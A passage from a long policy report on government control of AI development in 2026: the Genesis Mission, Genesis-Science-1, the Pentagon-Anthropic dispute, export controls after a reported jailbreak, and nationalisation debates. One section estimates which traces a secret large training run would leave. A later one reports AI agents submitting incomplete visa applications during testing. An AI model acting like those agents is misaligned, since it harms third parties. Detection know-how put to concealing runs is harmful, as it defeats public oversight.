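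If each chip peaks at about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and runs at 40% utilisation, 35,000 of them would perform 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP a second and pass California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 33 days. HUMAIN would therefore have enough computing power for a frontier-scale run if it used every chip for that purpose, but it has promised much of its planned capacity to customers such as Elon Musk's xAI. The licences also give the US government leverage over both companies, because it can refuse the next shipment, and this leverage would matter more with each new generation of chips.

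### Budgets, safety tests and military use

Neither the Chinese laboratories nor the Gulf developers publish accounts detailed enough to show what a particular model cost. Public announcements of funds and data centres don't show this either, because they combine spending on many projects over several years.

The record on safety testing is better, at least in Shanghai. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk management framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, and tested models from several developers for seven kinds of danger, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, deception, and the ability to copy themselves. The researchers concluded that no model had crossed a "red line", though many needed stronger safeguards, particularly against manipulation. The laboratory clearly has the expertise to run such tests, yet the evaluation section of Bai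 and colleagues' paper on Intern-S2-Preview, published a year later, covers dozens of scientific and general benchmarks but no safety tests.

VOA notes that China's government can require companies to undergo government security assessments, but its idea of safety includes keeping politically sensitive content away from users. A model that passed these assessments might still help someone design a weapon.

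In the Gulf, MBZUAI included safety tests in its K2 Think report, and the model did worst on cybersecurity and data protection. Nacar's small study of HUMAIN's chatbot included a few prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers. Neither is close to a systematic test for catastrophic misuse.

Military use is the hardest of the three to see. The United States put the Beijing academy on its trade blacklist in March 2025, alleging that it had helped develop AI for military purposes, which the academy denied. The Cairo Review, writing about Chinese AI laboratories generally, finds no evidence of deep involvement with the military. There is little public evidence for either position. Some of the research could plainly serve civilian or military purposes. For example, Bai and colleagues report that Intern-S2-Preview can identify the coding scheme and operating mode of a radar signal, which would interest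 both scientists and air forces.

Abu Dhabi's institutions overlap in a similar way. Faisal Al Bannai, the official who runs TII's parent council, has also chaired EDGE, the state arms company. TII researches drones and directed-energy weapons technology as well as language models. This overlap doesn't show that EDGE uses Falcon, but Falcon, K2 and the Intern models are open-weight, so any army could use them without the developers knowing.

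## The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission and other federal model-building

In November 2025, the US government began comparing the AI work of its national laboratories to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy runs the Genesis Mission through its 17 national laboratories to speed up scientific research. The mission is not an AGI project, and it depends on private companies for its most capable general-purpose models.

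### What the executive order created

President Trump launched the mission on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). The order calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" but never mentions AGI. It requires the energy secretary to use the government's scientific data to train "scientific foundation models", large models for fields such as chemistry or physics, and to create AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research.

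The centrepiece is the American Science and Security Platform, which should provide:

1. supercomputers and secure cloud computing for training and running models
2. agents that explore designs, evaluate experiments and automate routine work
3. tools for prediction, simulation and design
4. foundation models for particular sciences
5. secure access to public, proprietary and synthetic data
6. equipment for experiments and manufacturing that AI can partly run.

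The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to show the Platform working on at least one of them. In December 2025, Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and the mission's director, gave Congress an early example in which a scientist asks a question and the software books supercomputer time, waits for the results, analyses them and starts an experiment (FedScoop, *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*).

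The department eventually chose 26 challenges. IFP, a Washington think tank, argued in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* that this was too many, and asked the department to decide whether the Platform was mainly for scientists in general or for teams working on the challenges. That choice affects which models the laboratories need, since a general service can rely on a good commercial model while a fusion project may need one trained on fusion data.

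### Money and partners

The order provided no funding. On 10 December 2025 the department announced the first $320 million in awards, mostly to national laboratories. As Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, $30 million went to Argonne National Laboratory for the Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon, which is supposed to build self-improving models for science and engineering. Four laboratories shared $40 million for the American Science Cloud, which will distribute models and data to researchers. These two projects are at the centre of the mission but received less than a quarter of the total. The rest included AI research in areas such as high-energy physics and nuclear science, and some of the competitions had opened in 2024, the year before the mission began.

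Some of this money came from the July 2025 budget law. The law gave the department $150 million for AI models, mainly to clean and prepare scientific data, and gave its nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), another $115 million. Hill Heat's *Review of the Department of Energy Reorganization* (2025) treats the $150 million provision as Congress's authorisation for the mission.

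A week after the first awards, the department announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. The signatories had either answered a request for information or already had related projects with the laboratories, according to *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025). Signing therefore shows a company's interest, but not that it had promised a particular model or amount of computing time. A longer, undated list of partners on the department's website omits Anthropic without explanation.

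The Genesis Mission Consortium followed in February 2026. Its working groups cover model development, data standards, computing and robotics. It helps members find partners and respond to funding calls, but does not train models itself. TechWerx, an intermediary operated by the research institute RTI International, administers it (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, 2026).

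The Department of Energy (2026) announced that by July members had pledged more than $800 million in computing credits, access to models, expertise and some direct funding. By November, industry had pledged $2.5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Much of this is not cash, and a company that donates model use worth $1 million at list price may spend much less than that to supply it.

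The department's own grants went mostly to small research teams. It opened a $293 million competition in March 2026, received more than 5,000 applications and selected 278 projects in July. Universities led 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four, according to *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (Department of Energy, 2026). The largest was a three-year, $60 million project to make nuclear plants faster to build and cheaper to run.

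In October, the department announced another $159 million for 12 larger projects. In *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026), it began using "Super Intelligence" where it had used "AI" in earlier announcements, but the projects were of the same kind as before. They include a simulation of a fusion device, a larger database of RNA structures and a system for designing microchips that can survive in space. None of these is superintelligence in the sense used in the debate over a national AGI project.

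### New models and adapted ones

Staff from all 17 laboratories work on the mission's models team. Its April 2026 factsheet, *Genesis Mission Models Team*, describes a mixture of borrowed and new models, and other parts of the mission add more:

| Part of the mission | What it uses or produces | Where the model comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Research agents | Software that plans experiments and runs simulations | US companies' frontier reasoning models |
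| Tuned reasoning models | Frontier models adjusted for the department and the NNSA | Apparently companies, with further training for government use |
| Scientific foundation models | Models for materials, chemistry, physics and biology | Some adapted, some newly trained on laboratory data |
| Surrogates | Fast approximations of slow simulations | Some adapted, some newly trained on simulation results |
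| Reflection AI partnership | Open-weight models for the laboratories | Reflection AI, a US company |
| Genesis-Science-1 | A large open-weight language model for science | Arcee AI, with data and tests from the laboratories |

The laboratories train new models, but most are specialised and fall outside the definition of a frontier model. For general reasoning, they start from models that companies have built. This is sensible if the aim is better science, because tuning an existing model takes a small fraction of the computing power needed to train it, and the department has experimental and simulation data that companies lack.

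The drawback is dependence on suppliers. A company that offers a closed model over the internet can change or withdraw it, and a laboratory may need the same version for years to reproduce a result. The department has turned to open-weight models partly for this reason. In May 2026, Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* reported that Reflection would supply models to the national laboratories. Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin, told Axios that scientific discovery was impossible on a closed model. He was promoting his own product, and the models team evidently disagrees, since it wants its agents to run on the best models in US industry, most of which are closed.

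ModCon's first public release, in October 2026, was Genesis Agent Skills, a free package of guidance and workflows that helps AI coding tools with scientific software, safety checks and data handling. The department called it the first set of resources from ModCon and the American Science Cloud, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026). This release was not a model either. The consortium may have unreleased models, but ten months after the award there was little public evidence of the self-improving ones it was set up to build.

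### Genesis-Science-1

Genesis-Science-1, which the department and Arcee AI announced in July 2026, is the closest thing to a federal frontier model. Arcee is a San Francisco company that had 30 employees when VentureBeat profiled it in *Arcee's new open source Trinity Large Thinking*. The model is the first product of the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which aims to produce open-weight models for science. The Department of Energy (2026) formally announced the initiative on 7 August.

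Arcee finds the computing power, prepares the data, trains the model and releases it. The laboratories supply scientific material, such as experimental data and records of supercomputer runs, and they set tasks and judge the results (Arcee AI, *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*). In its announcements, Arcee doesn't mention a payment from the department or identify who is providing the computers. Under the definitions used here, the model is not state-run, because Arcee, a private company, controls its training and release. Whether it is state-backed depends on how much public money or computing time Arcee receives.

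The new model will have about a trillion parameters and build on the next generation of Arcee's Trinity models, according to Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026). The company has not said how many parameters will be active for each token or how many tokens the model will train on, so outsiders cannot calculate its training compute. The previous generation gives a rough idea. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Thinking* lists about 398 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for each token, and 17 trillion training tokens. Multiplying six by the active parameters and the tokens gives about 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, roughly a third of the compute Abu Dhabi used to train Falcon-180B in 2023.

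If Genesis-Science-1 has the same proportion of active parameters as Trinity Large, it will use about 33 billion at a time. It would then need about 50 trillion training tokens to reach the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, three times as many as Trinity Large was trained on. A trillion parameters would make it one of the largest American open-weight models, but size alone would not put it near the frontier.

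There are no results to settle the question. Arcee promised to release the weights, a technical report and public demonstrations "later this year", but by late November there was no sign of a release or benchmark scores. The schedule was tight, with the first outside contributors given until 28 August to deliver text and code for early training, and until 14 September to deliver practice tasks and tests. Further rounds every three months suggest the department is also planning for later models.

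Outside contributors first send only a description of their material. According to the initiative's Department of Energy website, reviewers then check the material's scientific value, the rights to it, its technical feasibility and whether experts are available to support it before making a final selection. Contributors keep ownership and set the terms of use. Material from the laboratories must also pass the department's release review. That review matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developers cannot recall copies if the model turns out to have memorised something sensitive.

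Inside the laboratories, the model will work through software that records its prompts, code changes and conclusions. People will approve decisions about safety, security, publication and computing time, and the model will not have general access to the department's systems. But because these controls belong to the software around the model, anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Arcee acknowledges that each institution must design and enforce its own controls.

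### Who can direct a national laboratory

Contractors run all but one of the national laboratories, so the government directs most of the scientists indirectly. Under the executive order, the president's science adviser provides general leadership and guidance, and the energy secretary sets priorities. The secretary can put a political appointee in charge of daily operations. Gil holds that job and meets the 17 laboratory directors every week.

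Argonne's director works for UChicago Argonne, a company the University of Chicago set up to run the laboratory, so the Department of Energy gives formal instructions through its contract with the company. The company could object that a job was unsafe or outside the agreed work, but it would be reluctant to refuse outright, since the department judges its performance and can eventually give the contract to someone else.

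Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia belong to the NNSA, whose administrator reports to the energy secretary, not to Gil. Gil can coordinate the three laboratories' part in the mission but needs the NNSA's cooperation for anything that affects nuclear weapons work.

Congress can stop a project by refusing to fund it, and a company can refuse to license the model a laboratory wants to adapt, but neither can give orders to the laboratory's staff. The department has less power over Genesis-Science-1 than over laboratory projects, because Arcee is a partner and doesn't operate a government laboratory. The department can withhold data or refuse to use the finished model, but Arcee could presumably keep training it anyway.

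Project teams usually own what they invent under the mission, and the government receives rights to use the results (MeriTalk, *Energy GENESIS*). A company could therefore use public data and laboratory time to develop a product and then sell it.

### What Congress has asked about money and cuts

At the House science committee's hearing in December 2025, members of both parties asked what the mission would cost, how long it would take and whether it would work. Gil gave no timetable, but said he would measure progress by computing capacity, the quality of the data, how well the models solved problems and whether scientists used them. Lawmakers also asked about agents acting without limits and about foreign rivals copying the models. MeriTalk reported that Democrats were worried about data privacy and higher energy costs.

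Deborah Ross, the senior Democrat on the energy subcommittee, liked the idea but said that budget cuts would undermine it. The administration had proposed cutting the department's Office of Science by 7%, and had ended billions of dollars in grants and dismissed scientists. The next budget request proposed a deeper cut to the National Science Foundation, which has funded basic AI research for decades, from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion, as Liu (2026) reported in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, welcomed the $293 million for Genesis but said it could not replace that research.

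For the 2027 fiscal year, the White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. Both chambers rejected the request. A Senate draft in November 2026 allowed up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three other parts of the budget. Meanwhile, the laboratories continued at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. Gil told FedScoop that a funding shortage was limiting the mission's impact. About 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, but it is unclear how much of that was new money.

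In an interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was taking money from other research to pay for Genesis. The suspicion is understandable because he both directs Genesis and oversees the budget for basic physics, fusion and biology. Congress could check the claim by comparing what it appropriated for each programme with what the department spent.

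A dispute over grants outside Genesis has damaged trust in the department's accounts of its spending. The department cancelled $7.6 billion in clean-energy grants in October 2025, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the science committee in June 2026 that politics had played no part. Government lawyers then accepted in a court case that the cuts had depended solely on whether recipients were in Democratic-leaning states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump energy chief lied to Congress about canceled clean energy funds, lawmakers allege* (2026). Two Democrats, Zoe Lofgren and Gabe Amo, asked the Justice Department to consider charges against Wright. The Energy Department maintains that his testimony was correct.

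On 1 October Lofgren complained that the department still hadn't answered her requests about cancelled awards (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Demands Answers to Overdue Oversight Requests Regarding DOE Award Terminations*, 2026). As the senior minority member of the House Science Committee, she had little power to compel an answer. The Democrats won the House in November, and she was expected to chair the committee from January 2027. She told FedScoop that she wanted laws with more detailed instructions on how agencies spend their money (*House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*). Such laws would make it harder to move research funds into Genesis without Congress's consent.

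### Nuclear, military and intelligence work

Gil told the House committee that the Genesis Mission would use both open-weight and classified models, and that the department would treat the classified models like other sensitive data. One trade publication expects the NNSA to concentrate on classified AI development and advanced model capabilities (Jamison, *The Genesis Mission*, 2026).

The agency's unclassified record fits that account. A week after the executive order, it asked companies for information on "transformational AI capabilities for national security". In its factsheet, the models team promises frontier reasoning models tuned for the NNSA. The department's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* includes using AI to trace nuclear and radiological material to its source, which would help deter an anonymous attack. These documents show that the NNSA wants models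 for classified work. The word "tuned" suggests that it expects to adapt existing models, and the documents do not describe a plan to train a general-purpose model from scratch.

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, has also joined the mission. At the July summit it proposed seven challenges, in areas including quantum sensing, secure communications in space, fuels and critical minerals, according to the consultancy Everglade's *The Genesis Mission*. These are research problems that AI might help solve, and none involves building a general-purpose military model. The department has mainly relied on commercial labs for general-purpose AI. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

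The executive order does not mention the intelligence agencies. Documents about a science programme would be unlikely to describe the agencies' secret projects, so the omission is very weak evidence that they don't train their own models.

### What a secret training run would leave behind

The chance of keeping a training run secret depends on its size. The table assumes a 90-day run on chips that peak at 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and achieve 40% of that speed. It also assumes each chip costs $40,000 and draws two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking.

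| Training compute | Chips | Power | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (EU threshold) | About 1,300 | 2.6 megawatts | $50 million |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (California threshold) | About 13,000 | 26 megawatts | $500 million |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP (MacAskill's proposed limit) | About 130,000 | 260 megawatts | $5 billion |

Chip orders are probably the best clue to the largest run. Few companies make the chips, and their investors and customers follow deliveries closely, so an order for 130,000 would be hard to explain away. But an order for 13,000 could go through a contractor or cloud company without attracting much attention.

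A new 260-megawatt site would need power lines or generators, and its cooling equipment would show up in satellite images. Smaller training runs could use existing sites. El Capitan, the supercomputer at Livermore that the NNSA uses for weapons work, draws about 30 megawatts. Outsiders could not tell from its electricity use whether it was simulating a warhead or training a language model.

As in China, colleagues would notice if dozens of experienced researchers left well-known labs for unnamed employers. They would be less likely to notice if the researchers stayed in their jobs and did the secret work under contract.

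Federal contracts and budgets are recorded, but the records are not always public. Agencies can keep a classified contract out of public databases, and Congress approves secret spending in annexes that only some members and staff can read in detail. The NNSA's $115 million from the 2025 budget law would buy fewer than 3,000 of the chips in the table, so a larger run would need other funding. Some members of Congress ought to know about it, even if they could not disclose it.

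Outsiders would therefore be most likely to detect a large, separate government project, so the lack of visible traces is moderate evidence against one. It is much weaker evidence against a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on an existing government machine. If a commercial lab trained a model for the government in its own data centre, the chips, electricity and staff would look like the lab's ordinary business.

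Classified fine-tuning is even harder to detect, because an agency may need only a few hundred chips for a few days to train a company's finished model further on secret data. Gil's testimony and the models team's factsheet suggest the Energy Department intends to do something like this, but they don't reveal how capable the resulting models are or what the government will use them for.

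## US government control over private AI companies in 2026

The Genesis Mission depends on companies that the Energy Department does not control. In 2026, other parts of the US government tried to gain more say over those companies through threats or requests for cooperation. They sought influence over four decisions that private developers normally make themselves: what to train, when to release it, how customers may use it, and who gets the profit.

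### Soft nationalisation and its levers

In 2024, researchers who developed the idea of soft nationalisation, in which government control grows but the owners stay the same, listed thirteen groups of measures, or "levers". They ranked the options in each group from mild to severe. For example, the government could control training by first requiring companies to report large runs, then requiring them to seek approval or hold a licence, and finally banning runs above a certain size. It could control management by starting with advisers and eventually choosing a company's executives. Other levers apply to customers, uses and computing power.

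The researchers predicted that the United States would combine such measures as its security worries grew, and would take ownership only as a last resort. Private investors had put more than $1 trillion into the industry, some leading labs were closely tied to the other businesses of companies such as Google and Meta, and officials tended to credit private competition for the American lead in AI. For these reasons, the researchers thought a merger of the labs into one government project, which Leopold Aschenbrenner had forecast the same year, was unlikely.

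The Cairo Review describes a similar progression, in which the government first demands information about models, then sets conditions on training and release, and then brings the labs into military and intelligence work. In its account, seizure becomes a serious option only if those stages fail or a crisis occurs. The first stage began under President Biden, whose 2023 executive order on AI required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

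### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department started using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. That September, the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it then dropped all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

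The disagreement became public in February 2026, when Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. The department threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make Anthropic supply Claude on the government's terms, which implied that Claude was essential to national defence. It did not carry out the threat, and on 4 March Hegseth instead declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two procurement laws. This stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

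Courts disagreed about Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation made under 10 U.S.C. 3252 and found that the department had violated the company's right to free speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, the designation made under 41 U.S.C. 4713. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary and covered by its contract. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but said the law depended on the company's actions, not its motives.

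Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider on 13 October, arguing that the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

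The dispute gave the government more control over the use of Claude, but only within the Defense Department's supply chain. The department can remove Claude and tell contractors not to use it on defence work. It cannot make Anthropic train a version without the two restrictions, and the September ruling doesn't bar the rest of the federal government from buying Claude. Some parts of the department seem to have needed Claude more than others. In early June, reports suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in Chinese networks.

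The department could get what it wanted more easily by buying from other companies. In May it announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). These were contracts, so each company could refuse the terms, but it now knew that it might lose other defence customers too if it did.

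### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act gives the president several powers over private industry, and Congress has to renew most of them periodically:

- **Priorities.** The government can require a company to accept its order and fill it before other customers' orders. The government still pays for what it buys.
- **Allocation.** The government can direct how companies distribute materials, services and facilities. Before it controls distribution in the civilian market, the president must find that the item is scarce, essential to defence and not otherwise obtainable in sufficient quantity without serious disruption.
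- **Investment.** The government can offer loans, purchases and promises to buy in order to expand production.
- **Information.** The government can require companies to answer questions about their products and capacity. Biden's order relied on the act in this way.

The priority power would probably let the Pentagon put its own use of Claude ahead of other customers' when computing capacity was short. It is much less clear that the act could force Anthropic to change the model. Federal rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer that won't accept its established terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that it has never sold a Claude without restrictions, and that its usage policy is one of its normal terms. The government could answer that it wants the same model with fewer conditions, and no court has decided the question.

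The act does not let the president take over a company. The original version included a power to requisition property, which Congress let expire in 1953. An order for priority access to Claude would therefore leave Anthropic's owners, staff and research plans in place.

### Early access and the Fable 5 order

On 2 June Trump signed an order that asked leading developers to let the government examine their most powerful models before release. SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing* (2026) reports that companies would give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners received the model. The NSA would run classified tests to decide which models were powerful enough to qualify. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order mainly as a way to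 strengthen cybersecurity.

The order explicitly avoided a licensing system, so developers still decided whether to release their models. But The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives came to believe the government expected early access and regular consultation before major launches. A company that depends on federal contracts or export permission might well hesitate to refuse a nominally voluntary request.

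Later that month, the government used export controls to restrict access to Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, and the model went offline. Officials believed they had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. They gave Anthropic no evidence or details, and the company said the problem was limited and did not justify such broad restrictions. Public reporting suggests that Amazon's cloud service first alerted the government.

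Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before certain goods, software or technology reach foreigners. They are not designed to regulate what Americans may use at home, but an online service that cannot quickly separate foreign users from American ones may have to shut out everyone. The law is unsettled on whether answering a foreign user's question counts as an export, since the user receives text and not the model. The restriction mattered to allied countries too, because they rely on American models.

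The Fable 5 order came closer to direct control than any other government action in 2026, because it overrode a company's decision to release a model. But the restriction was temporary and covered only one model, and Anthropic was still releasing new versions in the autumn. The order gave the government no say in what Anthropic trained next.

The dispute exposed a gap in the law. The NSA, the Commerce Department, the White House and a cloud company all seem to have influenced the decision, but nobody had settled in advance which of them was in charge. The Cairo Review expects such disputes to produce more formal powers, and warns that sudden restrictions may push customers towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese, which the US government cannot switch off.

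The government tried to clear up the confusion at a White House meeting on 4 August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government kept the resulting rules private, which annoyed smaller labs. If only the companies at the meeting know what officials expect, newer competitors cannot easily comply, and outsiders cannot tell how much control the government has gained.

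### Public shares in AI companies

In the spring and summer, politicians and companies also discussed whether the public should own part of the AI industry. OpenAI suggested a 5% public stake. Trump expressed interest in early June in the government owning shares, and senior officials held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about buying shares or splitting profits. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to own 50% of large AI companies and proposed a bill on public ownership.

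For a company worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion and a 50% stake $500 billion. The smaller stake would give the public a share of any profits but few votes, so the company would keep making its own decisions. The larger one could let the government block major decisions and, with support from a few other shareholders, choose the board. The government's influence would depend on the voting rules. The separate public fund that Kalash recommends would give the public a share of profits without control of the company.

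The administration had a precedent in Intel, the chip manufacturer. In August 2025 the administration took a stake of about 10% in the company, largely by converting grants that Congress had already approved into shares. The leading AI labs have no known grants of that size to convert. They could donate shares to the public, but a federal agency would need legal authority to accept and manage them. Buying shares would require money from Congress.

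No public stake in a leading AI lab had taken effect by early December 2026, so the government had no share in these labs' profits. Even a small stake would create the conflict Kalash warns about between the government's roles as shareholder and regulator, because delaying a profitable model would cost the government money.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (An executive order issued the same day told agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allowed, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days.) Each company promised four layers of oversight:

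1. controls that monitor a model during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for unintended hacking
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement creates neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common testing method. A company may therefore choose its own assessors. The accord sets no penalty for breaking its terms, although Trump called it "morally binding". Its text, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), suggests that turning the promises into law may later make sense.

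At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each would also "aim to" hold a board committee meeting by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The dates will make it easier to check whether a company has kept its word. But no legal power backs the accord, and the companies still control training, release and use, and keep the profits. Microsoft and Amazon, which sell computing power to many AI developers, did not sign.

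### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force on AI led by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, on 4 October. Its vice-chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026; Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

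The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October and has 120 days to recommend how the government should handle advanced AI. The deadline is 12 February 2027 if the period began at that meeting, or 1 February if it began with Trump's announcement. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The force commissioned a risk study from the president's science advisers and assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to build a system for labs to report security breaches and jailbreaks.

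In its first case, the task force put informal pressure on Anthropic, whose AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website while the company was testing them between May and August. Clayton said officials told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems and to prevent a repeat. He describes the incident in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. The task force's charter reportedly includes the question of whether the law should require labs to report such incidents.

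Mandatory reporting would give the government information but no power over training or release. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed extending it to development by making companies disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Officials would then have a better chance of noticing if AI research began to speed up sharply.

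The government's own testing centre is poorly equipped to use such information. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the Commerce Department, has an annual budget of $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast, found that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Supporters of the change hope it will bring the centre more attention and money, while critics fear that politics will influence its findings.

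Democratic Representatives Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer doubted that a task force could achieve much without supporting legislation. The task force can make recommendations and coordinate agencies that already have powers, but creating it did not transfer any of the four decisions to the state.

### What would need Congress or compensation

In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. That ruling would be a serious obstacle to a president who tried to seize an AI lab by executive order. Even if Congress authorized the seizure, the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution would require the government to pay the owners "just compensation", which is usually the property's market value.

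| Step | New law needed? | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Put government orders for a model first | No, under the Defense Production Act | The government pays for the order |
| Demand reports on training and tests | Possibly not, but a new law would be more secure | Usually none |
| Restrict foreign access | No, under export-control law | Usually none |
| Require a licence for all large training runs or releases | Almost certainly | Usually none |
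| Buy a large stake from willing owners | Probably, at least to provide the money | The purchase price |
| Take over a company or its models | Yes | Market value |

These are general rules, and a court might treat an extreme restriction on a company's business as a taking of its property. Compensation would also be hard to calculate, because much of an AI company's value comes from expected future profits, and seizure might drive away the researchers needed to earn them.

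Congress could become more active in 2027. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the incoming House and 56 in the Senate. If all of them supported an AI bill, it would need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by Trump, who opposes binding regulation, would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican House members. Wiblin thinks narrower measures have better prospects, including incident reports to Congress and possibly "kill switches" for AI systems. A takeover of the labs has no comparable support, although a recent draft bill by Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence.

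### The argument over nationalisation

Supporters of public ownership want the public to share the wealth that AI creates, particularly if AI replaces many workers. A government that held shares would gain as the companies rose in value, without waiting for taxable profits. Sanders's proposed 50% stake would do this on a large scale.

Other supporters of state control care more about who has authority over dangerous systems. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release because it considered the model too powerful, and The Cairo Review argues that Anthropic thereby conceded the main premise behind state control, that some AI capabilities are too important to treat as ordinary products. If so, supporters can ask why a company's executives should decide who gets access. They can make the same point about the Pentagon dispute, since voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Formal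 government ownership might also be more accountable than the improvised Fable 5 decision, because Congress and the public would know whom to blame.

These arguments support different kinds of ownership. A passive stake would share wealth but leave executives in charge of dangerous models, while control over model releases would not by itself help displaced workers. Public ownership would also give more power to whichever government was in office, which could worry people who agree with Anthropic about mass surveillance.

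In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes every form of nationalisation, including small stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that people learn which ideas work when companies are free to compete and fail. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to choose which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop, and they would be tempted to protect their choices from newcomers. He also sees a danger to free speech, based on the history of government control over communications technology.

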